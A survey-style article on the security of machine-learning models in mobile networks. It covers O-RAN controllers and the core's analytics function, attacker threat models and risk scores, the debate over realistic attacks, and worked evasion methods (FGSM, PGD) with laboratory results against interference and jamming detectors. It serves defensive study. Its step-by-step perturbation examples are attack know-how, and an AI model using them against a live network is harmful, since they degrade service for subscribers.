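# Security of machine learning in mobile networks

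## Where machine learning is used in a mobile network

Mobile operators use machine learning to forecast traffic, choose which cell should serve a phone, switch off idle equipment to save energy, find faults and sort customer complaints. Attackers can target any of these models. They can feed a model misleading measurements to cause a wrong decision, corrupt its training data so that it learns the wrong patterns, or use carefully chosen queries to extract what it has stored about subscribers. The damage depends largely on where the model is in the network and what its output changes.

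### The parts of the network

A phone or any other connected device, called "user equipment" (UE) in the standards, communicates by radio with a base station. The base stations and their control software form the radio access network (RAN). The RAN connects to the core network, the central systems that authenticate subscribers, manage their sessions and route their traffic. *AI/ML security in mobile telecommunication networks*, a paper from the equipment maker Ericsson, also includes a transport network that links the sites, an interconnect network that leads to other operators, and the management systems that staff use to configure and monitor the other parts.

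Traffic crosses these parts on separate "planes". The user plane carries calls and data. The control plane carries the signalling that registers a phone or moves it from one cell to another. The management plane carries configuration, alarms and performance counts. Most of the models described below use signalling and management data. They seldom need the content of a call or a web page, but signalling alone shows where each user is at a given time.

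For a long time, each base station came from a single manufacturer. The radio unit, the baseband unit and the protocol between them were all proprietary, which tied an operator to its supplier (Kirana, Keyela and colleagues, *ML-Enabled Open RAN*, 2026). O-RAN, a concept dating from 2018, splits the base station into a radio unit, a distributed unit and a central unit with open interfaces between them, so an operator can buy them from different companies. O-RAN also gives outside software a standard place to connect.

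### The components that contain models

In O-RAN, the place for machine learning is the RAN intelligent controller (RIC). There are two RICs, which differ mainly in speed. According to ETSI's *O-RAN Architecture Description* (2026), the near-real-time RIC runs control loops of roughly 10 milliseconds to 1 second. It hosts applications called xApps, often from third parties, which read data about individual phones or cells over the E2 interface. Over the same interface, the RIC can monitor a base station function, steer it by policy or override it, to the extent that the base station exposes that function. Each base station component connects to only one near-real-time RIC, but one RIC can serve many components, so a faulty xApp can affect many of them.

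The non-real-time RIC is part of the RAN's management framework and runs control loops longer than a second. Its applications are called rApps. It uses the A1 interface to send policies and extra information to the faster near-real-time RIC and to help it manage models. It can also change the RAN's configuration through the management interfaces. A1 policies are temporary and are lost when the near-real-time RIC restarts, but they take precedence over the standing configuration while they are in effect.

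Much of the research on these controllers uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and adjusts itself according to a reward. Kirana and colleagues attribute its popularity to how quickly radio conditions change. Because the model adjusts to rewards, it keeps learning from whatever feedback the network gives it.

A network can use learned control without a RIC. 3GPP, the global standards body for mobile networks, has also specified support for models in ordinary base stations and their management systems, to save energy, balance load and handle moving phones. In one arrangement from a 3GPP draft on load balancing, the management system trains the model and the base station runs it. A neighbouring base station may contribute predictions of its own load.

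The main component with models in the core network is the Network Data Analytics Function (NWDAF), which collects data, trains models and supplies predictions to other functions. *Towards Network Data Analytics in 5G Systems and Beyond* (2025) traces it back to Release 15 of the 3GPP standards, where its initial job was to tell the policy function how heavily loaded a network slice was (a slice is a virtual network with its own share of resources). It now has two logical parts, according to 3GPP's *Network Data Analytics Functional Description*. The analytics logical function (AnLF) performs inference, running a trained model on fresh data and supplying the resulting statistics or predictions. The model training logical function (MTLF) trains models and provides them to others. An operator can put both in one NWDAF or in different ones (Taksande, Kiran and colleagues, *AI/ML in 3GPP 5G Advanced*,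 2025), so a model may cross the network before it is used. Several parties can also use federated learning to train one model without pooling their data.

According to ETSI's *Security aspects of using AI/ML techniques in telecom sector* (2025), the NWDAF collects events from the functions that handle mobility, sessions, policy and subscriber records, plus data from the management system and outside applications. It can use these to flag a device that behaves abnormally, such as one that repeatedly switches between neighbouring cells. Release 19 added forecasts of signalling storms, which are sudden floods of control messages, and changed how the network sets service quality. Taksande and colleagues write that the policy function previously chose settings, checked how the service performed and tried again, sometimes several times. It can now request sets of settings from the NWDAF, with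 a predicted quality of experience for each. In both cases the NWDAF only provides predictions, and a wrong prediction does harm when another function acts on it.

Management data analytics does similar work for the network as a whole. It takes in the NWDAF's output along with alarms, performance measurements, configuration data and traces, and returns predictions, probable root causes and recommended actions. 3GPP's *TS 28.104* (2025) covers topics such as validating software upgrades, resource use and traffic steering. Management data analytics can also supply trained models, for example to a base station for finding and fixing coverage problems.

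Further from the radio, operators use machine learning in operations support systems, which staff use to track faults and repairs, and in business support systems, which handle billing and customer care. A language model may route a customer's written complaint to the right team, while other models estimate which customers are about to leave or which disks are about to fail. According to the ETSI report, conventional models are enough for many of these jobs, and generative models suit conversation or writing a new firewall rule once a conventional model has found a threat. Operators have also begun to use language-model agents, which plan tasks and carry them out with tools.

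Some models run at the radio link or in the phone. A model that works out a phone's position can run on the phone, in the RAN, in the core's location function or in the NWDAF. Other models handle link adaptation, choosing how densely to pack data onto the radio signal under current conditions. TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco (31 Oct-6 Nov 2026)* (2026) reports that the Bahraini operator Batelco will test an Ericsson scheduler that uses AI for link adaptation.

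A model can reach a phone over the control plane or the user plane. If the operator sends it over the control plane, the network's signalling security protects it, but a large model can crowd out the signalling. The user plane has room for large models, but the operator may be unable to see or control what arrives. In ETSI's example, an outside party supplies a model for optimising handovers, and customers will blame the operator if calls drop.

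### One control loop, step by step

Traffic steering means deciding which cell should serve which phone. *Traffic Steering Use Case*, from the O-RAN Software Community, which writes open-source reference software for O-RAN, describes one version. It defines quality of experience as a phone's average throughput over a time window of adjustable length. The goal is the largest improvement for the worst-performing priority traffic.

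The loop begins on the non-real-time RIC, where software picks a group of phones and a target quality and sends both over the A1 interface to the near-real-time RIC. This stage runs on a timescale of more than a second, and the target can remain in force for much longer.

The base station tells the phone what to measure, and the phone records the strength and quality of the signal from its own cell and from neighbouring cells. In 5G the operator can ask for periodic reports, at intervals from 120 milliseconds to 30 minutes, or for a report only when a specified event occurs, such as a neighbouring cell becoming stronger than the current one by a set margin. Even at the shortest interval, a controller with a 10-millisecond loop would run twelve times between two reports.

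The base station sends the data over E2 to the near-real-time RIC, which makes the prediction. The O-RAN Software Community puts the predictor and the steering function on the same controller, partly because there is a lot of data about each phone and partly because a prediction is of little use unless something acts on it quickly. *User Classification and Traffic Steering in O RAN* describes an xApp of this type. A support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between groups, picks out the phones with low throughput. Neural networks built for sequences then forecast the throughput of the cells, and a steering algorithm uses both results to start handovers.

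Suppose a phone receives its own cell A at −108 dBm, cell B at −103 and cell C at −106, where a number closer to zero means a stronger signal. The model forecasts 3 megabits per second on A, 2 on B, which is crowded, and 9 on C, so the xApp requests a handover to C. A rule that always picks the strongest signal would choose B instead. Prediction and decision together must fit into the window of 10 milliseconds to 1 second. The base station then carries out the handover, and its distributed unit continues to allocate radio capacity in its own loop, which can take less than 10 milliseconds.

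On cell C the phone gets 7 megabits per second, so the forecast was 2 megabits per second too high. The measurements, the decision and the outcome together make one training record. The O-RAN Software Community assigns the training of models for the near-real-time RIC to the non-real-time RIC. Training is therefore part of the slow loop, which takes more than one second, even when a run first gathers a day or a week of records. For stability, the ETSI architecture text requires the slow loop to take significantly longer than the fast one for any one use case. Otherwise the slow controller would keep correcting for effects that the fast one has not finished producing.

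Two features of this loop matter for security. It starts with data from a device that the operator does not control, and its results are used to train the next model.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Confidentiality is one of three headings under which security engineers sort harm. It means that only authorised people and systems can read the data. A model that predicts handovers may use a phone's location and likely path, so anyone who obtains that data, or can reconstruct it from the model, learns about a person's movements. The ETSI report notes that such data carries temporary identifiers for the phone and stays inside the 3GPP network. This lowers the risk, but a regular route between home and work can identify someone without a name.

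Integrity means that nobody has altered data, a model or its output without authorization. In the steering loop, an attacker who tampers with the input could make the model send phones to worse cells. Customers in one area would then get poor service even though all the equipment appeared to be working normally.

Availability means that the service works when people need it. O-RAN requires that base stations still be able to provide service if a near-real-time RIC fails, although some optimisation may suffer. An attack that only crashes the RIC should therefore make the network less efficient but leave customers connected. The rule does not cover a RIC that keeps running and issues bad commands.

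### The standards bodies and their documents

A handful of organisations write rules like that one. 3GPP writes the specifications for mobile networks and issues them in numbered releases. It is a partnership of seven regional and national standards organisations, listed in 3GPP's *TS 29.552* (2023), including the European body, ETSI. ETSI republishes 3GPP specifications under its own numbers. For example, ETSI's *Architecture enhancements for 5G System (5GS) to support network data analytics services* (2024) is the 3GPP specification for the NWDAF. ETSI also has its own committee on securing AI. The O-RAN ALLIANCE specifies the open RAN as an extension of 3GPP's RAN, and its *76 new or updated O-RAN technical documents released since July 2025* gives the current total as 143 titles. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, publishes security guidance for the industry and leaves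 the radio and core protocols to 3GPP.

Standards documents differ in how binding they are. In 3GPP, a study item examines whether and how a new feature could work, and a work item then produces the specification. A study usually results in a technical report, which describes problems and possible solutions. A technical specification contains requirements, marked by the word "shall", which a supplier must meet to claim conformity. A specification has no legal force until a contract or a law refers to it. Of the two ETSI documents this section uses most, the O-RAN architecture description is a specification and uses "shall" for the rule on controller failure. The other, the report on AI in telecoms, has no "shall" among its defined verbs and no normative references, so a supplier can ignore all its advice on attacks and defences and still conform to every specification. Announcements can blur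 this distinction. For example, the O-RAN ALLIANCE listed a new technical report on resiliency under "new specification titles".

### How far deployment has gone in 2026

In October 2026, executives at two large American operators, AT&T and T-Mobile, described their networks to Reuters. AT&T has automated the analysis of trouble tickets and, in some cases, the repair itself. When a site fails, T-Mobile uses AI to automatically adjust the antennas of nearby working sites to cover the gap. AT&T's chief technology officer, Jeremy Legg, said that handing whole networks over to autonomous systems was still "years away" because complex problems need people.

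T-Mobile's best-known example is Winter Storm Fern in January 2026, but the published figures for it disagree. Reuters, citing T-Mobile's technology chief John Saw, reported that the self-organising network restored coverage to about 66% of customers within an hour and 90% within eight hours. T-Mobile's *Every Second Counts* (2026), a press release from May, put the shares of affected customers at 68% and 98%. The difference matters mainly at eight hours, when 10% of customers were still without service by one account and 2% by the other. Both sets of figures come from the company, and neither source explains the difference or estimates how recovery would have gone without the software. The release also mentions tens of thousands of automated adjustments during the storm, which is good evidence that the system makes more changes than control-room staff could make by hand.

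The controllers are also becoming more common. According to TelecomTV, Verizon plans to deploy Ericsson's controller across the United States in 2026 and to test rApps that detect faulty cells and explain the causes. Verizon has already used an rApp of its own to remove manual work from handovers between radio technologies for home broadband. Ericsson says the platform that includes the controller has more than 100 rApps from over 100 members, so code from many suppliers could end up near the RAN.

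Operators often measure their progress on a six-step scale from TM Forum, an industry association, which runs from Level 0 (fully manual) to Level 5 (fully autonomous). Voice&Data's *Ericsson, DNB advance autonomous 5G network operations in Malaysia* reports that the Malaysian operator DNB has reached Level 4 for three of five categories of RAN fault. DNB says these three make up 98% of its daily incidents. This fits with Legg's "years away", because the validation covers particular tasks and people still supervise the system. In RCR Wireless News' *The Agentic Network* (2026), the French operator Orange describes a similarly gradual path, in which software first assists staff, then recommends actions, then acts within set limits, and only later coordinates operations across the network's domains. Telefónica aims to reach Level 4 in Spain, Brazil and Germany by 2030, according to TelecomTV's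 *Telefónica is all in on autonomous networking*.

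## Who can reach a model, and by what route

People other than the operator's engineers may be able to interfere with the steering loop at several points, in different ways. For example, a customer with a modified phone can report false signal measurements, while a contractor with a login to the training server can rewrite a month of records. Security engineers record these differences in a threat model, a description of who the attacker is, what they can read or change (access), what they understand about the system (knowledge) and what they want (goal).

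### Access, knowledge and goal

*Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Analysis and Remediation in Open Radio Access Network* (Habler, Bitton and colleagues, 2022) separates access to a model from access to its data. An attacker who can query a model may see its confidence in each possible answer, or only its final decision. If the model rates a signal "poor" with 51% confidence, an attacker who sees that figure knows that a tiny change to the input could change the answer, while one who sees only "poor" has to find such a change by trial and error. Access to data ranges from altering the reports sent by one's own phone to editing the finished training set, including its labels.

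In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internal parameters and can calculate which change to an input will do the most damage. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not know these parameters. Habler and colleagues divide black-box attacks into interactive ones, where the attacker sends inputs and observes the outputs, and complete ones, where the attacker never interacts with the model and instead trains a substitute on similar data and develops attacks against it. These attacks can succeed because an input that causes an error in one model often causes an error in another model trained for the same task. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the algorithm but not its settings.

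*AI/ML specific Threat Modeling in Mobile Networks* (Kumar, 2024), a master's thesis written with Nokia, uses the "box" terms only for what an attacker knows about the model and lists access separately. That is probably the clearer usage, because anyone can download an open-source model and study every parameter without having any access to the operator that runs it.

Attackers' goals fall under confidentiality, integrity and availability. In one attack on availability that Habler and colleagues describe, the attacker makes a quality-of-experience model wrongly rate one cell as the best for every phone, so the network sends all the phones to that cell.

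### AI as tool, defence and target

Ericsson sorts the security questions about AI by the role AI plays. Attackers can use it as a tool, for example to search for software flaws, to work out which cell sites serve prominent customers or to write convincing messages to network engineers. Operators can use it for defence, for instance to recognise false base stations, which impersonate real ones so that phones connect to them. Attackers can also target the models that operators run.

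One incident can involve several of these roles. Ericsson gives the example of attackers who use AI-driven tools to automate the poisoning of a model that manages handovers, so AI is both tool and target. A learned model that detects false base stations is a defence, but it can also be a target, because anyone who wants to run a false base station has a reason to fool it.

### Threats to a model and threats to its surroundings

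Ericsson also distinguishes threats to a model's environment from threats specific to learned models. The environment includes the servers, databases, software and deployment procedures around the model. Attacks on it, such as copying files from a badly protected server, could also target a billing system, and Ericsson points out that such an attacker might compromise a model without knowing it was there. Model-specific threats exploit how a model learns or responds, and include evasion (altering its input), poisoning (corrupting its training) and privacy attacks (extracting information about the training data or the model).

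A rogue xApp can attack the network without attacking the model. In the earlier steering example, the model forecasts 9 megabits per second on cell C and 2 on cell B, and the steering application requests a handover to C. Suppose another xApp on the same controller then overrides the request and sends the phone to B. The customer gets 2 megabits per second, even though the model received true measurements and made a reasonable forecast. Retraining the model would not help. The operator needs a controller that refuses handover commands from applications not authorized to issue them.

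*Implementing and Evaluating Security in O-RAN* (Groen, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) classifies an xApp whose actions conflict with those of legitimate applications as a backdoor attack on AI. That seems right only if a learned model inside the xApp produces the conflicting action in response to a trigger. If ordinary code issues the command, the conflict does not come from a model.

Small changes to this case can change how it is classified. If the xApp instead raises the stored load figure for cell C, the model may forecast 1 megabit per second there and leave the phone on A, where it forecasts 3. This is evasion, even though the attacker got in through a storage permission. The original override can also affect training. If the log pairs the requested cell, C, with the 2 megabits per second that the phone received on B, the next model will learn that C is slow. The distinction is therefore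 more useful for classifying the steps of an attack, each of which needs its own defence, than for classifying whole attacks.

### From outside: a phone or a radio transmitter

An attacker can reach a model most easily through a phone, because anyone with a subscription has one. The attacker can change the phone's reports, movements and traffic. Groen and colleagues give the example of a phone that reports low throughput when its throughput is high. A phone doesn't give the attacker access to other subscribers' reports or the model's internals.

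How much the phone learns from the network's response is less clear. *Wild Networks* (Apruzzese, Vladimirov and colleagues, 2022) describes a "myopic" attacker, who sees nothing beyond their own device. The network turns the phone's raw data into features, gives those to a model, and passes the model's output to a network function that also takes in other information, such as the actions of other phones. If the attacker exaggerates how weak cell C is and no handover follows, the false report may have worked, or C may have been full. Habler and colleagues assume the phone learns a little more. They treat the serving cell as a decision the phone can see, so an attacker can use false reports as queries and read handovers as the answers.

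What an attacker can observe depends on the network function. A phone can detect a handover, but it will have more trouble inferring how the network has divided power among many users. Apruzzese and colleagues tested a limited attacker, who did not need to break in, against six published uses of machine learning in 5G. The attacks degraded the models, though less than white-box or black-box attacks did.

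An attacker with radio equipment doesn't need a subscription, but has to be within radio range. The attacker can receive whatever nearby equipment sends unencrypted, add noise, or imitate another signal. The main advantage of this route is that it changes what uncompromised phones measure. If someone jams the frequency of cell C, every phone nearby will accurately report poor quality, and a check for false reports will find nothing wrong. Habler and colleagues mention a jammer and a device that fakes satellite positioning as ways to manipulate a model's inputs. They rate this "medium" in difficulty, compared with "easy" for manipulating the raw data through a phone.

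### From inside the radio network: a base-station unit or an xApp

A compromised base-station unit can read the reports of every phone it serves, alter them before they reach the controller, and ignore or misapply the commands that come back. An intruder on the link between the unit and the controller can do much the same if encryption or authentication is missing. Groen and colleagues describe false performance reports sent to the near-real-time RIC and malicious control actions sent to the base station. Encryption keeps out an intruder on the link but not a compromised unit, which holds the keys because it is one end of the link.

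How much of the model is visible from the unit depends on where the model runs. Habler and colleagues consider five layouts for machine learning in O-RAN. In three, the supplier of the base station's software sees only raw data. In the other two, the supplier also learns the model's settings and confidence scores, and in one of these it also has the training data. Habler and colleagues consider it much harder to falsify data from a cell than from a phone, since the attacker has to break into the cell first. Kumar leaves this route out, assuming that a physical base station and its data channels are secure. That assumption is easier to defend for a sealed unit from one manufacturer than for O-RAN, where several companies may supply the parts.

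An attacker can supply a malicious third-party xApp that the operator itself installs. Habler and colleagues explain that O-RAN applications can read telemetry, exchange messages, and read from or write to shared storage. A malicious one therefore needs no software flaw to get started. In the reference software for traffic steering, one xApp computes figures for phones and cells and stores them on the near-real-time RIC. A second is due to check them for anomalies every 10 milliseconds. It reports any phones with poor service to a third, which asks a fourth for predictions. If a rogue xApp can write to the same records, it can change a figure after the first xApp stores it and before the others read it. This depends on how the storage identifies each application and restricts what it may write. A digital signature on the application would not rule out tampering, because it shows who supplied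 the code, not how the code will behave.

*Zero-Trust Strategies for O-RAN Cellular Networks* (Katsis, Karim and Bertino, 2025) finds gaps in current O-RAN guidance on how operators vet third-party xApps, rApps and models before admitting them, and on how precisely they define what each may do afterwards. *Security and Privacy in O-RAN for 6G* (Liang and Zhang, 2026) argues that open interfaces give attackers more ways in, but that modular software lets an operator isolate and patch one component without waiting for a single manufacturer to update the whole system.

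### Insiders and suppliers

An insider already has access through their job, so they may not need to break in. According to Kumar, someone who can reach the elements inside the RAN can alter both the training data and the live inputs. Someone who helped build or maintain the model may also be able to change its parameters. An insider who only observes can still do harm by recording inputs with their matching outputs, which are enough to train a copy of the model.

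Authors disagree about who counts as an insider. Kumar takes the operator's point of view and counts only the operator's employees. This makes the manufacturer's development team, maintenance staff and outsourced workers external, although some of them know the model far better than most of the operator's employees. Habler and colleagues count every stakeholder in the system as internal, including suppliers. They don't assume that insiders have bad intentions, because someone else can use a supplier to get in, as attackers did when they reached customers through the software company SolarWinds.

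Suppliers whose products are lower in the stack can compromise more of the system. In Habler and colleagues' analysis, an application developer controls one application, while the developer of the controller platform can compromise every application on it. The supplier of the underlying container software or hardware can compromise everything that runs on top of it.

An attacker can tamper with a library or a model long before the operator deploys it. Kumar describes an outsider who modifies an open-source framework that the model depends on, without entering the network. Ericsson cites research in which malware hidden inside a model passed through defensive systems. An operator that downloads a pre-trained model and adapts it to its own data could bring in such malware.

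An outside provider of data or models can have even more power. Habler and colleagues assume that this attacker fully controls the training set, the training process and the model, although their table of capabilities lists only a phone for the provider. They add that the provider may control some phones. Such a provider could plant a backdoor during training and send the trigger over the air months later.

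### Turning attackers into scores

Habler and colleagues use these capabilities to rank attacks. They match 13 families of attack to six attackers: application developers, platform developers, container-software suppliers, hardware suppliers, user equipment, and outside providers of data or models. For a given use and attacker, an analyst grades each relevant capability from 0 to 1, with higher grades for a stronger attacker. The likelihood of an attack is the average grade of the capabilities it requires, and the risk is:

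risk = effectiveness × impact × likelihood

Effectiveness is also a number from 0 to 1, based on earlier research, and impact goes up to 10 in the worked example. An attack that requires three capabilities with grades of 0.8, 1 and 0.6 has a likelihood of 0.8. If its effectiveness is 0.5 and its impact is 10, the risk is 4.

The worked example covers malicious phones attacking a traffic-steering model. White-box poisoning has the highest risk, 7.90, based on an effectiveness of 1, an impact of 10 and a likelihood of 0.79. White-box evasion follows at 7.29. Evasion by an attacker who sees only the model's decisions scores 3.64, because it is half as effective as white-box evasion. Poisoning ranks high partly because the network keeps retraining on data from phones, which are untrusted and easy to buy.

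But the top two scores depend on the debatable assumption that an attacker with a phone knows the model itself, because O-RAN is open and the attacker can look the model up. Elsewhere in the same analysis, this attacker has only general knowledge of the model's task. The assumption is fair for an operator that runs the published reference model unchanged. For an operator that trains its own model and keeps it private, the white-box attacks should not count. The highest-scoring attack would then be an evasion attack at 5.26, in which the attacker builds a substitute model from data collected with their own phones.

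Averaging the grades is also a weakness, because grades of 1, 1 and 0.1 average 0.7 even though an attacker who needs all three capabilities will probably fail at the third. The worked example partly avoids this by giving zero to attacks that need confidence scores, which a phone never receives, but the published formula has no such rule. The formula's scores are more useful for showing which assumption most affects a ranking than for comparing a 7.90 with a 7.29.

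### The dispute over realism

*Defending Against Adversarial Attacks in 6G*, a study by Sanon, Sant and Schotten at the German AI research centre DFKI, argues that many published attacks pose little practical risk to mobile networks and that operators should not pay to defend against all of them. It starts from a general risk model by Raff and colleagues, in which exposure is the probability of an attack multiplied by its cost. The defence it considers is a robust model, which is built to stay accurate on manipulated inputs. Such a model is often less accurate on normal data, and Sanon and colleagues estimate that it costs 100 to 1,000 times as much to develop as an ordinary one.

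A calculation from Raff and colleagues shows how little accuracy an operator can give up for robustness. Suppose an ordinary model is right 95% of the time, and 1% of its inputs come from an attacker who always succeeds. The model is then right on 95% of the other 99%, or 94.05% of all inputs. A robust model has to be at least that accurate overall to be worth using, even before counting the cost of training it.

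This treats all errors as equally bad, but Sanon and colleagues acknowledge that some attacks do much more damage than an ordinary error. If each successful attack does as much damage as ten ordinary errors, and the robust model errs equally often on normal and manipulated inputs, the break-even accuracy falls to about 86.3%. Whether the robust model is worth using therefore depends heavily on what it controls.

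Sanon and colleagues sort 13 published methods into four categories. FGSM, for example, shifts each input value slightly in the direction that most increases the model's error. UAP computes a single alteration meant to work on many different inputs.

| Category | Criterion | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | Reasonable chance of success and measurable impact; justifies a robust model | FGSM, JSMA, UAP, ATNs, GAP++ (all white-box) |
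| Solvable | Practical, but existing techniques can stop it | ZOO, UPSET, ANGRI, CG-ES (all black-box) |
| Unrealistic | Unlikely to occur without negligence | DeepFool (white-box), DaST (black-box) |
| Impractical | Needs so much information or computing that the attacker's cost is unreasonable | L-BFGS, advGAN (both white-box) |

The general argument is sensible, but the ranking doesn't follow from it very well. All five "realistic" methods are white-box, and Sanon and colleagues describe white-box attacks as the least practical. They rate DeepFool lower because it requires access to the model and doesn't target a chosen wrong answer, but they count UAP as realistic even though it has the same two limitations. The ranking mostly measures how few resources a method takes to run once the attacker has the model. For an operator, the harder question is usually how the attacker would get the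 model.

Sanon and colleagues propose to stop black-box attacks in the "solvable" category, such as ZOO, by monitoring queries and limiting their rate. If the attacker is a phone, its queries are measurement reports, which the network requests. A phone can send 10,000 reports in 20 minutes at the shortest reporting interval of 120 milliseconds, but needs about 208 days at the longest interval of 30 minutes. The operator can therefore slow an attacker considerably, but if it applies the longest interval to every phone, it will steer honest phones using outdated measurements.

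Apruzzese and colleagues argue that researchers usually assume attackers have more access than is realistic. A white-box attacker would have to break into a well-protected part of the network to read the model, and even a black-box attacker may need to be inside the network to see the model's output. They therefore think researchers should study attackers who have only a phone.

Others reply that it is reasonable to assume a break-in. Ericsson's *Securing an Open AI-Driven Mobile Network*, a 2026 paper written with AT&T, recommends that a mature defence treat the adversary as already inside the network. This is part of zero trust, which grants no access based on network location. The paper cites Salt Typhoon, in which state-backed intruders established themselves in several operators' networks at once. An intruder with such access might be able to copy a model file, which would satisfy the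 white-box assumption.

This reply shows that white-box attacks are possible, but it does less to explain why an intruder would use them. Someone who can send commands to base stations can disrupt service directly, as the rogue xApp does when it overrides a handover. Manipulating the model makes more sense for an intruder who wants to stay hidden, because the bad decisions come from the operator's own software and may look like ordinary forecasting errors. The effects of poisoning could also outlast the intruder's access, because the corrupted model remains after the operator closes the stolen account.

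The experiments so far can't show how often these attacks would happen. Apruzzese and colleagues worked from public data, because no 5G equipment with machine learning was available for such research and attacking a real network would have been unethical. Habler and colleagues demonstrated their attack offline, on a static data set from a simulator, while the reference software still lacked its prediction xApp. Sanon and colleagues concede that simulations often miss the randomness of real mobile networks. Neither their study, nor Habler and colleagues' study, nor Ericsson's 2024 paper describes an attack on a learned component in a live network. Salt Typhoon is evidence that attackers can get inside operators' networks, but AT&T and Ericsson do not report that the intruders touched a model there.

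## Inputs altered to mislead a working model (evasion)

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that a trained model gives a wrong output. The model itself is unchanged, so it works correctly again once it receives unaltered inputs. ETSI counts both misclassification and missed detection as evasion.

Let f be the model, x the true input and δ the change. The attacker looks for a δ, with size at most ε, that makes f(x + δ) differ from f(x). A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong answer, such as "switch off both cells". The size is limited because large changes are easy to catch. For example, a simple range check will reject a signal strength of +500 dBm, regardless of the model's output.

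### Evasion, jamming and false reports

A jammer transmits so much power that the receiver can't recover the wanted signal, and this works equally well whether or not the receiver uses machine learning. An evasion attack sent by radio puts its power into a pattern that causes a particular model to make errors. Researchers usually compare the attack with random noise of equal power, because if the noise does as much damage, the attack is only jamming.

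*Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Ganiyu and colleagues in which an authorised user of O-RAN's analytics interface passed live traffic figures to a jammer. The jammer transmitted only when jamming would matter, and had about the same effect as one that is always on while using much less energy. This was jamming guided by network data rather than evasion, because it did not cause any model to misread its input.

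False reporting is harder to separate from evasion. A cell that claims twice its real throughput would mislead a fixed rule or an engineer as easily as a neural network. The rogue xApp that raised the stored load of cell C falsified data in this way, which counts as evasion in the broad sense. But research papers mostly use the word for a change that is calculated from the model's own weaknesses and is too small to alter the conclusion a person would draw from the data.

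### How an attacker calculates the change

Suppose an interference detector takes three readings, a, b and c, and computes

score = 0.8a − 0.5b + 0.3c − 0.1

The detector raises an alarm when the score is above zero. During real interference, the readings a, b and c are (0.5, 0.4, 0.2), which gives a score of 0.16 and an alarm. An attacker who can move each reading by 0.12 lowers a and c, which have positive weights, and raises b, which has a negative weight. The readings become (0.38, 0.52, 0.08), the score drops to −0.032, and the detector raises no alarm.

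Each of the three readings can move up or down by 0.12, which gives eight combinations. Only this one silences the alarm, so choosing the directions at random would succeed one time in eight.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does the same for a model with any number of inputs:

x' = x + ε·sign(∇L)

L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct answer. Its gradient, ∇L, shows how the loss changes with a small increase in each input, and "sign" keeps only whether the loss rises (+1) or falls (−1). In the example, the correct answer is "interference", so the loss grows as the score falls. The signs are (−1, +1, −1) and ε is 0.12.

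The advantage of calculated changes over random noise grows with the number of inputs. In a linear model with n weights of equal size, n calculated changes have n times the effect of one, while random changes mostly cancel and typically add up to about √n times. Calculated changes are therefore about 128 times as effective as noise for a picture of 128 by 128 points, but less than 8 times as effective for 60 readings. Neural networks aren't linear, so these figures are only a guide, but they explain why a change too small to matter in any single reading can change the result.

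Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the method in small steps of size α:

xₙ = clip(xₙ₋₁ + α·sign(∇L(xₙ₋₁)))

After each step, the attacker recalculates the gradient, and "clip" pulls back any value that has moved more than ε from the original. In the example, three PGD steps of 0.04 reach the same point as one large step, and clipping cancels a fourth. PGD gains nothing here because the detector's weights never change. In a neural network, the gradient differs from point to point, so several small steps can cause a wrong answer when one large step doesn't.

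Both methods need the gradient, so they suit a white-box attacker or one with a good enough substitute model.

### The first attacks on controller models

In *Experimental Study of Adversarial Attacks on ML-based xApps in O-RAN*, Sapavath, Kim and colleagues (2023) ran an interference classifier as an xApp on a near-real-time RIC in a laboratory. The classifier had to tell a clean signal from one with chirp interference, which sweeps across frequencies, or continuous-wave interference, which stays on one. Its input was a scalogram, a picture of how a signal's energy is spread over frequency and time. The attacker, who had full knowledge of the model, used a malicious xApp to edit this input in the shared database.

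On synthetic 5G signals with three classes, the classifier was 99.9% accurate before the attack. Projected gradient descent (PGD) with an ε of 0.04 reduced its accuracy to zero, while the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) at high power reduced it only to about the one-third expected from guessing. On public recordings, which included a fourth class, accuracy started at 98.5%. Both methods cut it sharply, PGD more than FGSM.

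These errors mattered because the base station used the classifier's output to choose its response. It switched to a simpler modulation against chirp interference, changed frequency against continuous-wave interference, and did nothing for a clean signal. After the attack, it often chose the wrong response. Sapavath and colleagues plot a fall in average capacity and a rise in lost bits but give no totals. The experiment simulated the base station and its users in MATLAB, so it is better evidence about the classifier than about a working network.

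Chiejina, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN*, used real radios instead of a simulated network. Their base station, phone and jammer transmitted over the air in a laboratory LTE/5G network, and an xApp detected whether the jammer was active. The evasion still took place in the database, where a malicious xApp with full knowledge of the model edited the stored data.

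Chiejina and colleagues tested two versions of the detector. One took spectrograms (pictures of signal energy) of 128 by 128 points as input. The other took four performance figures (the signal-to-noise ratio, the bit rate, the share of blocks received with errors, and the modulation setting) over 15 time windows, for a total of 60 values. With an ε of 0.1, accuracy fell from 98% to 0% for spectrograms and from 97.9% to 3.7% for performance figures. They also found spectrograms easier to attack in general, and attribute this to the larger number of values in a spectrogram.

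The base station adapted its modulation when the detector found jamming, but when the attack hid the jammer, the station kept the highest setting, which is fast but easily disrupted by interference. In a 180-second test with the jammer on for the second half, throughput fell and the block error rate rose. The results are given as curves, so the size of the loss is hard to state. The jammer was deliberately strong so that a missed detection would have a large effect, and a weaker one would have done less harm.

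FGSM reduced throughput slightly more than PGD, although PGD is in theory the stronger method. Chiejina and colleagues attribute this to PGD taking five steps instead of one, which made it slower to alter the newest data. An attacker has to change the data before the detector reads it, and the full control loop took about 546 milliseconds with spectrograms and 56 with performance figures.

A third early study, *Exploiting and Securing ML Solutions in Near-RT RIC* (Dayaratne, Vo and colleagues, 2024), analysed what a malicious xApp could do to a traffic-steering system made up of one rApp and five xApps. It ran no experiment, and evasion is only one of the attacks it considers. Its most useful point here is that an attacker may not need access to the database. The steering xApps send each other messages, and the software that distributes their routing tables may not check who sent an update.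 A false table could redirect a request for a throughput forecast to an impostor. Protecting only the stored data would not prevent this.

### Attackers with less knowledge

The attackers in the two experiments knew the model completely, the assumption that critics find least realistic. Gajjar and colleagues dropped this assumption in 2025. Their black-box attacker saw only the model's inputs and final answers, but still needed a lot of access, through a malicious app that could read and alter data on the controller.

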